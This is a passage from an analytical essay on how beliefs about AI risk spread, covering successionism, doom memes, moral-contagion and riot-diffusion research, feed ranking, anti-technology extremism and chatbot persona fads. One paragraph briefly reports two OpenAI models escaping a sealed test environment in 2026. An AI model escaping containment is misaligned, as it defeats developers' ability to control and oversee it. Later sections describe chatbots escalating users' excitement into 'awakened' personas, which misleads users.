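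- Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they build it anyway. Almost all of them also want to think of themselves as good.
- Even if nothing goes wrong, AI may make human skill and achievement seem pointless, which is sad to think about.
- The prospect of extinction is dreadful in itself.
- People like to be on the winning side, and AI looks like winning.
- The last few centuries have taught people that technological progress is good, and warnings about AI contradict that lesson.

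Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as human-level AI gets nearer. The stories most likely to catch on are therefore those in which these people are heroes, history is on their side and the future is good.

Kulveit thinks people usually build such a story from older ideas, including Moravec's "mind children" and the Futurists' worship of strength. These ideas also include contempt for humans as cruel and irrational, guilt about what people have done to animals and the environment, and the civil rights movement's lesson that it's wrong to exclude anyone from moral concern. Together, they make an engineer who is risking everyone's life seem to be helping a better species into the world.

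He calls successionism a less common way out for builders. They can also tell themselves that it's better if the good guys get there first, that they have to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't so high.

The psychology behind this account is less certain than it looks. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students who got $1 for this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got $20 did, presumably because $20 was a good enough reason to lie. By that logic, AI engineers with very high salaries already have a reason to do their work and should need a flattering story less than most people. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported repeating a related experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who had freely chosen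 to write an essay against their own opinion changed their minds no more than people given little choice, although dissonance theory predicts that they should. Both groups changed their minds more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but dissonance may not be the reason.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended parties and conferences with Silicon Valley's AI workers and interviewed many of them off the record. According to Qureshi, who introduced a podcast interview with her, their motives are a mixture of optimism about humanity, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and a wish to secure their own future. A few hope that machines will run the world. These motives fit Kulveit's account, which lists optimism and inevitability and says that successionism is rare. But when Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all said they had no idea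 and that it was a scary time, so any comforting story that has spread among them has not reassured them much.

### The comforts of doom, hype and fatalism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that somebody could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about beliefs in doom and many notes on them, so it is fair to apply his test to his own side.

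Belief in near-certain doom is frightening, but it can also be appealing. One LessWrong reader wondered whether a very high estimate of the risk might be more comfortable to hold, because further bad news hardly hurts and nobody has to feel that their own failure made the difference. Another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know a hugely important secret. Believers can also see themselves as heroes, as the builder does in Kulveit's account.

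Someone who decides that AI is only hype no longer has to fear extinction, or worry that a machine will soon do their job. The belief must be tempting for writers, programmers and academics who have spent decades acquiring a skill. It also lets them feel cleverer than people who believe the hype.

Fatalism removes guilt, since nobody has a duty to attempt the impossible. Another commenter compared AI with death, which people handle by accepting it, avoiding the subject, or deciding that it gives life meaning. Successionism resembles the third response, but the commenter expected acceptance to be the most common response to AI. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls found widespread worry about AI, and they give little sign that ordinary people are drawn to the comfort of successionism.

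Every position relieves some discomfort, and it took only a few sentences to explain how. That ease is a reason to be suspicious of the method. The same explanation fits both despair and hope, so we can't use it to predict which will spread.

### Why a comforting belief can still be true

Having a selfish reason to believe something doesn't make the belief false. Patients who believe a lump is harmless because they badly want it to be may well be right, and a biopsy is the way to find out. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it.

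Why someone holds an opinion affects how much weight to give it. Suppose an engineer says that AI succession would be good. If he would be 60% likely to believe this whether it was true or false, because it flatters him either way, then his belief is no evidence for it. If he would be 60% likely to believe it if it were true and 30% likely if it were false, his opinion should double a listener's odds that it is true. A flattering motive can make his opinion worthless as evidence, but it doesn't by itself make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke.

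One commenter thought Kulveit risked undermining nearly all beliefs, including his own, by explaining them by the comfort they bring and ignoring the possibility that people had reasoned their way to them. Kulveit answered that successionism needs a special explanation because, unlike the rule of stopping at a red light, it doesn't help anyone predict or coordinate anything, and because hardly any philosophers endorse it. This is reasonable, but it relies on having already judged the arguments for successionism to be bad. He would have done better to rebut those arguments at length before asking why people believe them anyway.

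### An old religious pattern

Critics often say that talk about AI repeats a much older story about the end of the world. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the pattern of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that ends in a perfect age, and matches it to talk about AI.

| Stage | In religious movements | In talk about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The world is sinful or unjust | Human bodies and minds are flawed and mortal |
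| Prophecy | A prophet warns of what is coming | Technologists announce superintelligence |
| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | Job losses and social upheaval |
| Final crisis | Good and evil meet in battle | A misaligned AI threatens everyone |
| Rescue | God or a messiah intervenes | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| New age | A kingdom of peace | Abundance, space travel and life without bodies |

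The millenarian pattern fits Kurzweil and Moravec fairly well, but it fits the people who want to stop AI much less. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that a catastrophe would lead to paradise or that the worthy would survive it. PauseAI wants to avoid the catastrophe, whereas millenarians usually think it has to happen. Thelot has combined the optimists' paradise with the pessimists' catastrophe, and few people believe the whole story.

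West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a sceptical blog post, treats the two camps as sects of one movement, whose members agree that AI will bring big changes soon and disagree only about whether those changes will be wonderful. This is partly true, since the camps grew out of the same mailing lists, but two groups can share a premise because it is correct.

Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less of a concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow, because warnings about nuclear war also had prophets, a sinful world and a final fire, and nuclear weapons were a real danger. Thelot's Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse offers a better argument. Every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, which is a fair reason to begin with a low estimate of the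 risk. Still, most of the predictions came from scripture or revelation. And if a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to add it to the list, so the list would contain only failures whether or not the danger was real.

The main reply is that people can test technical forecasts. When Musk says AGI will arrive in 2025, people can check in 2026. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the larger claim about extinction can't be tested this way, and indeed nobody could observe extinction and then revise their opinion. One reader thought it unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. But the larger claim has smaller consequences that people can check. Anyone who thinks AI systems will be hard to control should expect some of them to get around their developers' limits. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed-off test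 environment in 2026, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter about pacing development. The escape is modest evidence for the warnings, and years of testing without any such incident would have been modest evidence against them.

### Four memes

The phrase "p(doom)" uses the notation for a probability to mean a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. It began as something of an inside joke among people who worried about AI, and became popular in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. It lets strangers compare their outlooks on AI in a few seconds. But the number doesn't specify what counts as doom, when it would happen, or whether the estimate assumes that people try to prevent it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the risk, has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety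 researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's estimate is much more specific because it covers only extinction and sets a time limit.

A single p(doom) figure can leave out a lot. A commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gave a two-in-six chance to outright doom, three in six to his own model being wrong, and one in six to AI keeping humans in a reserve or as pets. His p(doom) is 33% if only outright doom counts and 50% if the last outcome does too. Either figure could be higher, since things could also go badly if his model is wrong.

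The shoggoth comes from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which shapeless creatures bred as slaves rebel against their makers. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth, and then drew the same model after training on human feedback as a shoggoth wearing a small smiley mask. Companies do first train a model on a vast amount of text and then train it to be polite, as the drawing suggests, and the politeness doesn't reveal how the model works. Tetraspace told The New York Times that the creature stood for an alien way of thinking, but viewers can easily take it to mean that the model is secretly evil. Nobody has shown that a model contains a hidden creature with wishes of its own. The later training also changes the same numbers that produce everything else the model does, so a mask may be the wrong picture.

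People who want to ban AI sometimes call for a "Butlerian Jihad". The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), set thousands of years after a revolt in which humans destroyed all thinking machines and made it a religious crime to build another. Readers usually assume that Herbert was alluding to Samuel Butler, who called for a war against machines in an 1863 letter. The slogan replaces a complicated treaty with a thrilling story in which humans have already won. It leaves out the inspectors a treaty would need and the feudal empire that followed the revolt in the novel. Herbert's characters also give a reason for the revolt that has little to do with extinction: men with machines had enslaved other men. Anyone who hears "jihad" without having read the book may think the speaker wants a holy war.

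The history of "permanent underclass" shows variation and selection more clearly. In 1980s America, "underclass" meant people caught up in crime, joblessness and dependence on welfare. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an analysis by Pulsar, which sells social-media monitoring, found "permanent underclass" scattered across online discussions of inequality, with no particular link to AI. During 2025, people in Silicon Valley began using the phrase to describe what AI might do to everyone else, and Kyle Chayka brought it to the public in a New Yorker article. Chayka traced the thinking to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who doesn't seem to have used the phrase in public.

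In the AI version, as Sun explains it, people have a limited time to get rich before machines can do all the work and everybody is stuck in their current class. Some founders responded by working twelve hours a day, six days a week. By mid-2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was using the phrase to argue for a wealth tax, people without cheap mortgages were applying it to themselves, and cryptocurrency promoters were selling ways to escape. Many others used it only as a joke. Pulsar noticed that people rarely use it as an insult, unlike "NPC" (a background character in a video game), perhaps because it is too close to something they really fear.

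Sun acknowledges that most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* also disputes the prediction, arguing that people always want more things, so workers displaced from one job can move to another. That argument has held for past technologies, but it is weaker if machines can also do the new jobs. The article also warns that generous AI-funded welfare could create the underclass people want to avoid. The slogan leaves out these arguments, and it ignores elections and taxes, which could change who owns what at any time.

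### Do moral and emotional words travel further?

To measure what makes people share a message, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change for *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They counted words that were moral, emotional or both ("hate", for example, is both). Each extra word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20% more retweets, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the author's number of followers. Purely moral words made almost no difference, and tweets expressing sadness spread less. On guns and climate, the effect of moral-emotional words was stronger among people who shared the author's politics, so such language may rally people who already agree more than it persuades others.

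*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* outlines a common explanation for why morally charged posts spread. People share them to show loyalty to their group, the wording catches the eye, and the platform's design rewards both.

*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) tested the finding on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, and in one of those the effect vanished after the usual adjustments. The researchers also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared, an absurd measure meant to show that huge collections of tweets contain many meaningless correlations. The letter count was associated with more sharing in four of the six sets, and predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did in five.

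Members of the original team responded with a larger study, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages, following a preregistered plan, and found an effect of 15% per word. They also combined 27 studies by five laboratories and estimated an effect of 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) detected moral content with a language model instead of a word list, and found that this content predicted sharing in seven of the nine earlier datasets. Their work is unfinished and concerns moral content in general, so it supports a slightly different claim. The model agreed with human judges only 72% of the time.

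The correlation now looks real, though smaller than it first seemed. None of these studies shows that the words cause the sharing, because people may use stronger language about events that everyone would have talked about anyway. Negative wording also doesn't always predict more sharing. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative wording predicted retweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and positive wording didn't. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in a tweet about COVID-19 research was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect.

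Wording may matter less to the spread of AI warnings than this research suggests. When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post got more than 100 million views. Mrinank Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier, warning that "the world is in peril", and got about 1 million. If views rise in proportion to shares, and each moral-emotional word adds 20% to shares, Coxon would have needed about 25 more such words than Sharma to get 100 times as many views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing. Most Americans had turned against new data centres by then, and several of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. Lichtenberg adds that a false warning can spread just as easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

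### Objections to memetics, and how to test Kulveit

The study of memes has a poor record as a science. *Some ideas on (anti)memetics*, a blog post by an enthusiast, says that the field died in the 2000s because researchers couldn't agree on basic definitions or how to do empirical research. The field's main journal closed in 2005. In the final issue, Bruce Edmonds, who studies social simulation, argued that the analogy with genes had explained almost nothing that researchers couldn't explain without it.

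Memes are harder to divide into units than genes. A biologist can read out a gene letter by letter, but it's much less clear whether Warren's "permanent underclass" and the mortgage joke are one meme or two, since they share the words but make different claims. People also rebuild an idea from what they remember and already think, rather than copying it as cells copy DNA, so a change may owe more to the listener's mind than to competition between versions.

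More seriously, the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. Someone could say that successionism spread because it relieved some discomfort, or that it failed to spread because people found it too distasteful. One of Kulveit's readers complained that words like "memetics" lend authority to the familiar claim that opponents believe whatever suits them, without any test that might prove it wrong.

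Researchers could test Kulveit's predictions. They might survey engineers on the day they join an AI company and again two years later, alongside similar engineers at other technology firms. If the share who favour succession rose from 5% to 15% in the AI group but stayed at 5% in the other group, that would support him. If the AI group starts at 15% and stays there, people who already hold those views are choosing the job, and the discomfort of doing it doesn't explain their views. Researchers should also ask the engineers how uneasy they feel about their work, because if Kulveit is right, the uneasy ones should convert more often and feel better afterwards.

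An experiment could test Kulveit's claim that successionism appeals to the people who build AI partly because it casts them as heroes. Researchers would write two versions of a successionist essay, identical except that one praises AI builders, and randomly assign AI engineers and nurses to read one version. If Kulveit is right, the praise should persuade more of the engineers and make little difference to the nurses.

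## How ideas spread between people and across platforms

A person can learn the term "p(doom)" from a single post, but a single post rarely leads anyone to chain a company's door shut. Sociologists explain this difference by distinguishing simple from complex contagion. A simple contagion, such as measles or gossip, can spread through one contact. In a complex contagion, people adopt an idea or behaviour only after several contacts have reinforced it.

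### When one contact is enough

Epidemiologists measure a simple contagion by its reproduction number, R, which is how many new people each carrier infects on average. For a post on social media, it is roughly

R = people who see each share × chance that a viewer shares it too

If each share reaches 50 people and 1.6% of them pass it on, each share leads to 0.8 more on average, so R is 0.8. Those 0.8 shares lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five shares including the original. If 2.4% pass it on, R is 1.2 and each round is bigger than the last.

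This growth stops when the post starts reaching people who have already seen it. In the simplest epidemic model, a post with an R of 1.2 reaches about 31% of the population before it dies out, and one with an R of 2 reaches about 80%.

An average can mislead when a few accounts have millions of followers. "The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion" (2016), by Sharad Goel and colleagues, examined about a billion cases of people sharing news, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter. Some popular items spread through long chains of people, but popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast. Coxon's resignation post got more than 100 million views, and a few very large accounts may have done more to spread it than friends telling each other.

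### When people need several contacts

Damon Centola and Michael Macy set out the theory of complex contagion in "Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties" (2007). They gave four reasons why contact with one person may not be enough to spread a belief or behavior. Some actions, such as protests, are more worthwhile when more people take part. A surprising claim is easier to believe from several sources than from one. An odd activity looks more respectable when friends join in, and excitement builds when people are together.

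None of this matters much for a slogan. A person can say "permanent underclass" at a party without risking anything or needing anybody else to say it, but sitting down in front of OpenAI's door risks arrest and perhaps a job, and achieves very little if nobody else joins in.

The sociologist Doug McAdam found evidence of this in records from the Freedom Summer of 1964, when mostly white students travelled to Mississippi to register Black voters. Some of the accepted students withdrew before going. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but the students who went had closer ties to other participants.

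An unpopular cause is much harder to start if people need contact with two members before they join. Suppose everyone has ten friends, and 1% of the population, scattered at random, has joined a movement. About 9.6% of people then have at least one friend in it, but only 0.4% have two or more. If membership rises tenfold, to 10%, those shares become 65% and 26%, so the share with two or more friends in the movement grows about sixtyfold. A single reproduction number can't describe a complex contagion, because the number of people each member recruits depends on how many members there already are.

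How an idea spreads also depends on who knows whom. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are especially good at spreading news because they connect circles of friends that otherwise have no contact. For example, a Stop AI member in San Francisco can tell a cousin in Leeds about a blockade, and the cousin can tell others there. But if people will only block a door after two of their friends have done it, the cousin won't start a branch in Leeds, because she knows only one member.

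*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested this idea on 1,528 people recruited through health websites. Each person made an anonymous profile and got six or eight "health buddies", whom they couldn't contact directly. Centola randomly assigned people to clustered or random networks. People had just as many buddies in both, but their buddies were often each other's buddies in the clustered networks and seldom in the random ones. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, open only to participants, their buddies got an email inviting them to register too.

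Over six paired trials, registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks as in the random ones, and reached an average of 53.8% of people compared with 38.3%. If registering were a simple contagion, the random networks should have done better, because fewer invitations would go to people who already had one. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register, and a third helped a little more. People who needed more invitations were also more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

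Registering for a website takes a minute, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about going to jail. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for harder things. It's also not certain what caused the result, because each extra invitation came from a different buddy, and people may have responded to a second reminder more than to a second person. One contact was evidently enough for many people, since registration spread to over a third of people in the random networks, where repeat invitations were rarer.

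Dean Eckles and colleagues showed mathematically, in "Long Ties Accelerate Noisy Threshold-Based Contagions" (2024), that long-distance ties can speed up the spread of a behaviour if people occasionally adopt it after a single contact. A risky movement may need close groups of friends to grow and occasional distant converts to start new groups.

### A hundred people in a square

People also look at how many others are already acting. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he joins in. Granovetter (1978) introduced the idea using riots as his main example. He assumed that people weigh the benefits of rioting against the risk of arrest, which falls as the crowd grows. An "instigator" has a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

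A crowd of 100 people in a square could have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same, the instigator would break a window and nobody would join in, because the other 99 people would each need to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a vandal.

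The example is somewhat contrived because it has exactly one person at each threshold. But Granovetter showed that a similar jump can happen when thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose people on average wait until 25% of a large crowd has joined. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, is 12 percentage points, about 4% of the crowd ends up rioting, but if it is 12.5 points, nearly everybody does. The slightly wider spread gives a few more people low thresholds, and they are enough to bring in the rest.

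Two publics can therefore hold almost identical opinions and behave completely differently. The AP-NORC poll measured what people think about AI, but not how many others would have to act before each person joined in. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference after Kaufmyn's sentencing. One would expect that turnout whether the public will never blockade anything or is only a few people short of a mass movement.

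This theory is hard to test because nobody can observe a threshold directly, and after a riot anyone can say that thresholds must have been low. Real people also watch their friends more closely than they watch the whole crowd, and may change their minds when the police arrive. Showing that unrest in one place caused unrest in another requires detailed records.

### How the Swing riots spread

In 1830 poor farm labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines and burning barns, and within months unrest had spread across much of England. These Swing riots were the country's largest rural uprising of the nineteenth century. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Aidt, Leon-Ablan and Satchell (2021) studied records of 2,818 incidents, which historians call riots although some were only threatening letters.

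Neighbouring villages share bad harvests and low wages, so riots in both don't prove that one caused the other. The researchers divided England into 10,335 parishes and the period from 28 June 1830 to 3 April 1831 into 40 weeks. They compared each parish with itself in other weeks, which cancels out anything about the parish that stayed the same, and they allowed for changes that affected the whole country. Then they checked whether a parish had more riots in the week after riots within 10 kilometres. News travelled slowly in 1830, which made it easier to see which riots came first. Modern unrest often spreads within a day or two, so researchers have little chance to see this.

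Each extra riot nearby was followed by 0.0029 more riots in a parish the next week. This is a large effect, more than half the average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. A typical parish had 34 neighbours, so one riot led to about 34 × 0.0029, or 0.10, further riots in the area. At that rate, which is a rough reproduction number, the unrest would soon have died out.

A different calculation puts the number at about 1.7 at the height of the unrest, enough for explosive growth. But that is probably too high for most riots, because it comes from comparing parishes that had any riots nearby with parishes that had none, and by November a further riot often took place where there had already been several.

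The researchers also tested several ways in which the unrest could have travelled:

| Possible carrier | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Riots within 10 km the week before | More riots |
| Fairs | A fair within 10 km the week before | More riots, mainly if there had been riots near the fair |
| Stagecoaches | A coach stop within 10 km | No clear effect on spread |
| Newspapers | A newspaper published within 10 km | No clear effect on spread |
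| Local organizers | Whether the parish had recently petitioned Parliament | Riots spread there more readily |
| News of arrests | Arrests within 10 km the week before | No clear effect on spread |

The result for fairs is especially convincing because the calendar fixed their dates, so rioters could not influence them. People seem to have heard at the Norwich fair of 27 November 1830 that local authorities were making concessions, and two days later riots broke out in several parishes around the city. The result for organizers is weaker because parishes that sent petitions also tended to have more people and more traders, so petitions may not be a good measure of activism.

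Arrests did reduce rioting the following week in the parish where they took place. They just didn't discourage the neighbours.

There is only weak evidence that the riots spread by complex contagion, with newspapers bringing the news and neighbours providing the encouragement to join. Newspapers made no difference, perhaps because most farm labourers couldn't read. The researchers had no records of friendships, so they inferred personal contact from short distances. They also didn't test whether two nearby riots had more than twice the effect of one, as complex contagion would predict. The size of the incidents provides slightly better evidence. Small ones, such as arson and threatening letters, spread about twice as readily as those that took a crowd, such as machine-breaking. That fits the idea that risky joint action needs more encouragement, but machine-breaking may also have spread less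 because it could only happen in villages that had machines.

The Journal of Politics, which published the study, successfully repeated the analysis. This guards against mistakes in the calculations but can't show that other riots spread the same way.

Local hardship also mattered. In *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) concluded that economic conditions triggered the riots, and that spread from place to place more than tripled the direct effect of changes in local conditions. To triple the total, each riot would have to set off about two-thirds of another, since 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on adds up to 3. That is well above the other study's average of 0.10, so it seems fairly certain that the unrest was contagious, but much less certain how contagious.

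Newer media may also work differently from the newspapers of 1830. Aidt and colleagues cite research on Russia, where the social network VKontakte helped protests spread after the 2011 election.

### What feed ranking changes

Most large platforms use software to rank the posts each person sees, largely by how likely that person is to reply, share or linger. Even a modest boost can make a post spread much further if it lifts R from just below 1 to just above it.

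*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) investigated which posts Twitter's ranking promoted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

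The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet selected by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's selection also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

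Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they rated its political tweets as less worth seeing than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same, which suggests that people object to insults mainly when their own side is the target.

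The study compared the feeds at a single moment, so it can't show that ranking has a lasting effect on opinions. The users studied were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the platform, now called X, has changed a good deal since.

In a later experiment that altered people's feeds, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, install a browser extension for ten days in summer 2024. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party, and flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. After three days of unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

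On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (plausible range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both results were only just statistically significant. While scrolling, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt about five points less angry, and people who saw more felt about five points angrier. There was no significant difference in emotions by the end of the experiment.

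Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties. But the effects are quite small. A treatment that removed 91% of the flagged posts would move a person's rating of the other party from 30 to 32. It isn't clear whether a year of the treatment would have a larger effect or whether people would get used to it. The participants were also partisans using desktop computers in the months before an election. During the 2020 election, large experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no effect on polarization.

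Neither Milli's team nor Piccardi's studied posts about AI. Most of their participants had probably supported a party for years, whereas few people think of themselves as accelerationists or as members of PauseAI. Feed ranking might affect opinions about AI more because they are newer and weaker, or less because there is less hostility to stir up.

### Who talks to whom about AI

In "Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter" (2024), Kunihiro Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about three million posts from 2019 to March 2023. The tone was mostly positive. Illustrators were an exception, mainly because they objected to the use of artworks to build AI systems. The data end just as the argument about extinction was reaching a wide audience, so they are better evidence of early enthusiasm than of current opinion.

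Mapping the connections between people can show whether opposing camps ever hear each other, which counting positive and negative posts can't. "Mind the Gap!" (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps the connections between researchers using 6,442 papers from major AI conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which includes work on existential risk, or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields.

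Complex contagions should spread easily within groups like these and with difficulty between them. A safety researcher may hear from five colleagues that extinction is a serious possibility, while an ethics researcher hears it from one acquaintance and dismisses it. But people can read and argue with each other on social media without writing a paper together, so the two fields may be less isolated than their co-authorships suggest.

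Clusters also don't prove that people persuaded one another, because people who already fear AI tend to follow others who do. In a 2009 study of how a new mobile service spread among some 27 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, Sinan Aral and colleagues found that similarity between friends explained more than half of what had looked like contagion. Researchers who track warnings about AI as they pass from friend to friend on X could easily mistake similarity for persuasion too. They can avoid this by randomly changing what people see, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

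Threats are even harder to measure. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, reported in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that online threats to sabotage AI data centres had multiplied over the previous year. Posts commonly argued that people should destroy the centres before the centres destroyed their livelihoods, and many named chief executives and mentioned their wealth. The report gave no counts and didn't explain how the posts were chosen. If comments about data centres rose from 10,000 to 50,000 a month and one in 1,000 was always a threat, threats would rise from 10 to 50 even though commenters had become no more violent, and security staff would still have five times as many threats to investigate.

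### Nature_Pilled and the followers of Kaczynski

On 3 April 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that he ran Nature_Pilled, an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. He wanted to destroy modern technological society and return to a pre-industrial way of life. He allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions and distributed instructions for making explosives and 3D-printed weapons.

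His alleged inspiration was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured 23. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, calls Kaczynski the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. This is the belief that people must destroy a technology or the whole technological system, by violence if necessary. GNET distinguishes people who aim only to destroy technology from extremists who add complaints about technology to another cause. Both groups spread their views on social media, despite their objections to technology.

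Kaczynski's popularity now crosses political lines. Lubrano has found hostility to technology among anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who disagree about almost everything else. Each movement has different reasons for this hostility and can take from Kaczynski whatever suits it.

Some of Ted Kaczynski's online followers are joking. His manifesto opens by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race, and people now use that sentence as a template, replacing the Industrial Revolution with whatever annoys them. They can repeat it without having read further or knowing much about his bombings. The joke spreads by simple contagion, meaning that one exposure can be enough for someone to pass it on, and this makes his serious admirers hard to identify.

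Calls for violence can also spread. In the spring of 2025, anarchist blogs circulated an appeal titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla", and attacks on Tesla dealerships followed in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. As with neighbouring parishes in 1830, a shared grievance may explain part of the pattern. Many people were already protesting against Musk's role in the US government, and some might have attacked his company without reading the blogs.

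Nature_Pilled's follower count of 200,000 doesn't show how many people saw its posts or were persuaded by them. Some followers may be fake or abandoned accounts, and others may be journalists, critics or people who follow it for pictures of forests. Instagram doesn't show followers everything an account posts, and Lubrano doesn't say whether the weapons instructions appeared on Nature_Pilled or somewhere else. Followers who did agree with its message may have agreed before they found the account.

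The follower count also doesn't show whether the followers know each other. If each is connected only to the account, the account can spread a slogan to all of them but is poorly suited to spreading risky collective action, which needs encouragement from several people. A private chat among twelve of the followers could be more dangerous than the account. Someone willing to act alone, however, doesn't need that encouragement.

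Nature_Pilled's follower count does not indicate how many of its followers are prepared to commit violence. There would be 20 such people if the rate were one in 10,000, but probably none if it were one in a million.

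## Chatbots as carriers of beliefs about AI

A chatbot can tailor an idea to each person and answer their objections, whereas a poster shows everyone the same slogan and a ranked feed mostly shows people what somebody has already posted. A user can also paste the chatbot's text into another company's chatbot, which will often continue in a similar way.

Suppose Martin asks a chatbot whether it has an inner life, and it gives a thoughtful answer that leaves the question open. Martin replies that this is exciting. The program builds each reply on the conversation so far, so his excitement makes the next replies more dramatic, and after an hour the text describes a mind waking up and gives it a name. Martin posts the transcript on Reddit, along with the prompt he thinks produced it. Other people try the prompt, get similar results and post those too.

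The reproduction number, R, works here as it does for an ordinary post, except that it also depends on how often the prompt works. Suppose 200 people see each post and 2% of them try the prompt. If it works half the time, and a third of the people it works for post a prompt of their own, R is 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67, and the fad dies out. If the company changes its model so that the prompt works 90% of the time, R rises to 1.2 and the fad spreads. These figures are invented, but an engineer who adjusts a chatbot's personality could plausibly start or end such a fad without knowing it exists.

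### Spiral personas

The best-known description of this loop is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). To investigate cases in which heavy chatbot use had apparently caused psychosis, Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found few cases of psychosis. Much more often, users believed they had awakened a persona, a named character with a consistent manner that the chatbot plays. Lopez called these "spiral personas" because their writing constantly returned to spirals.

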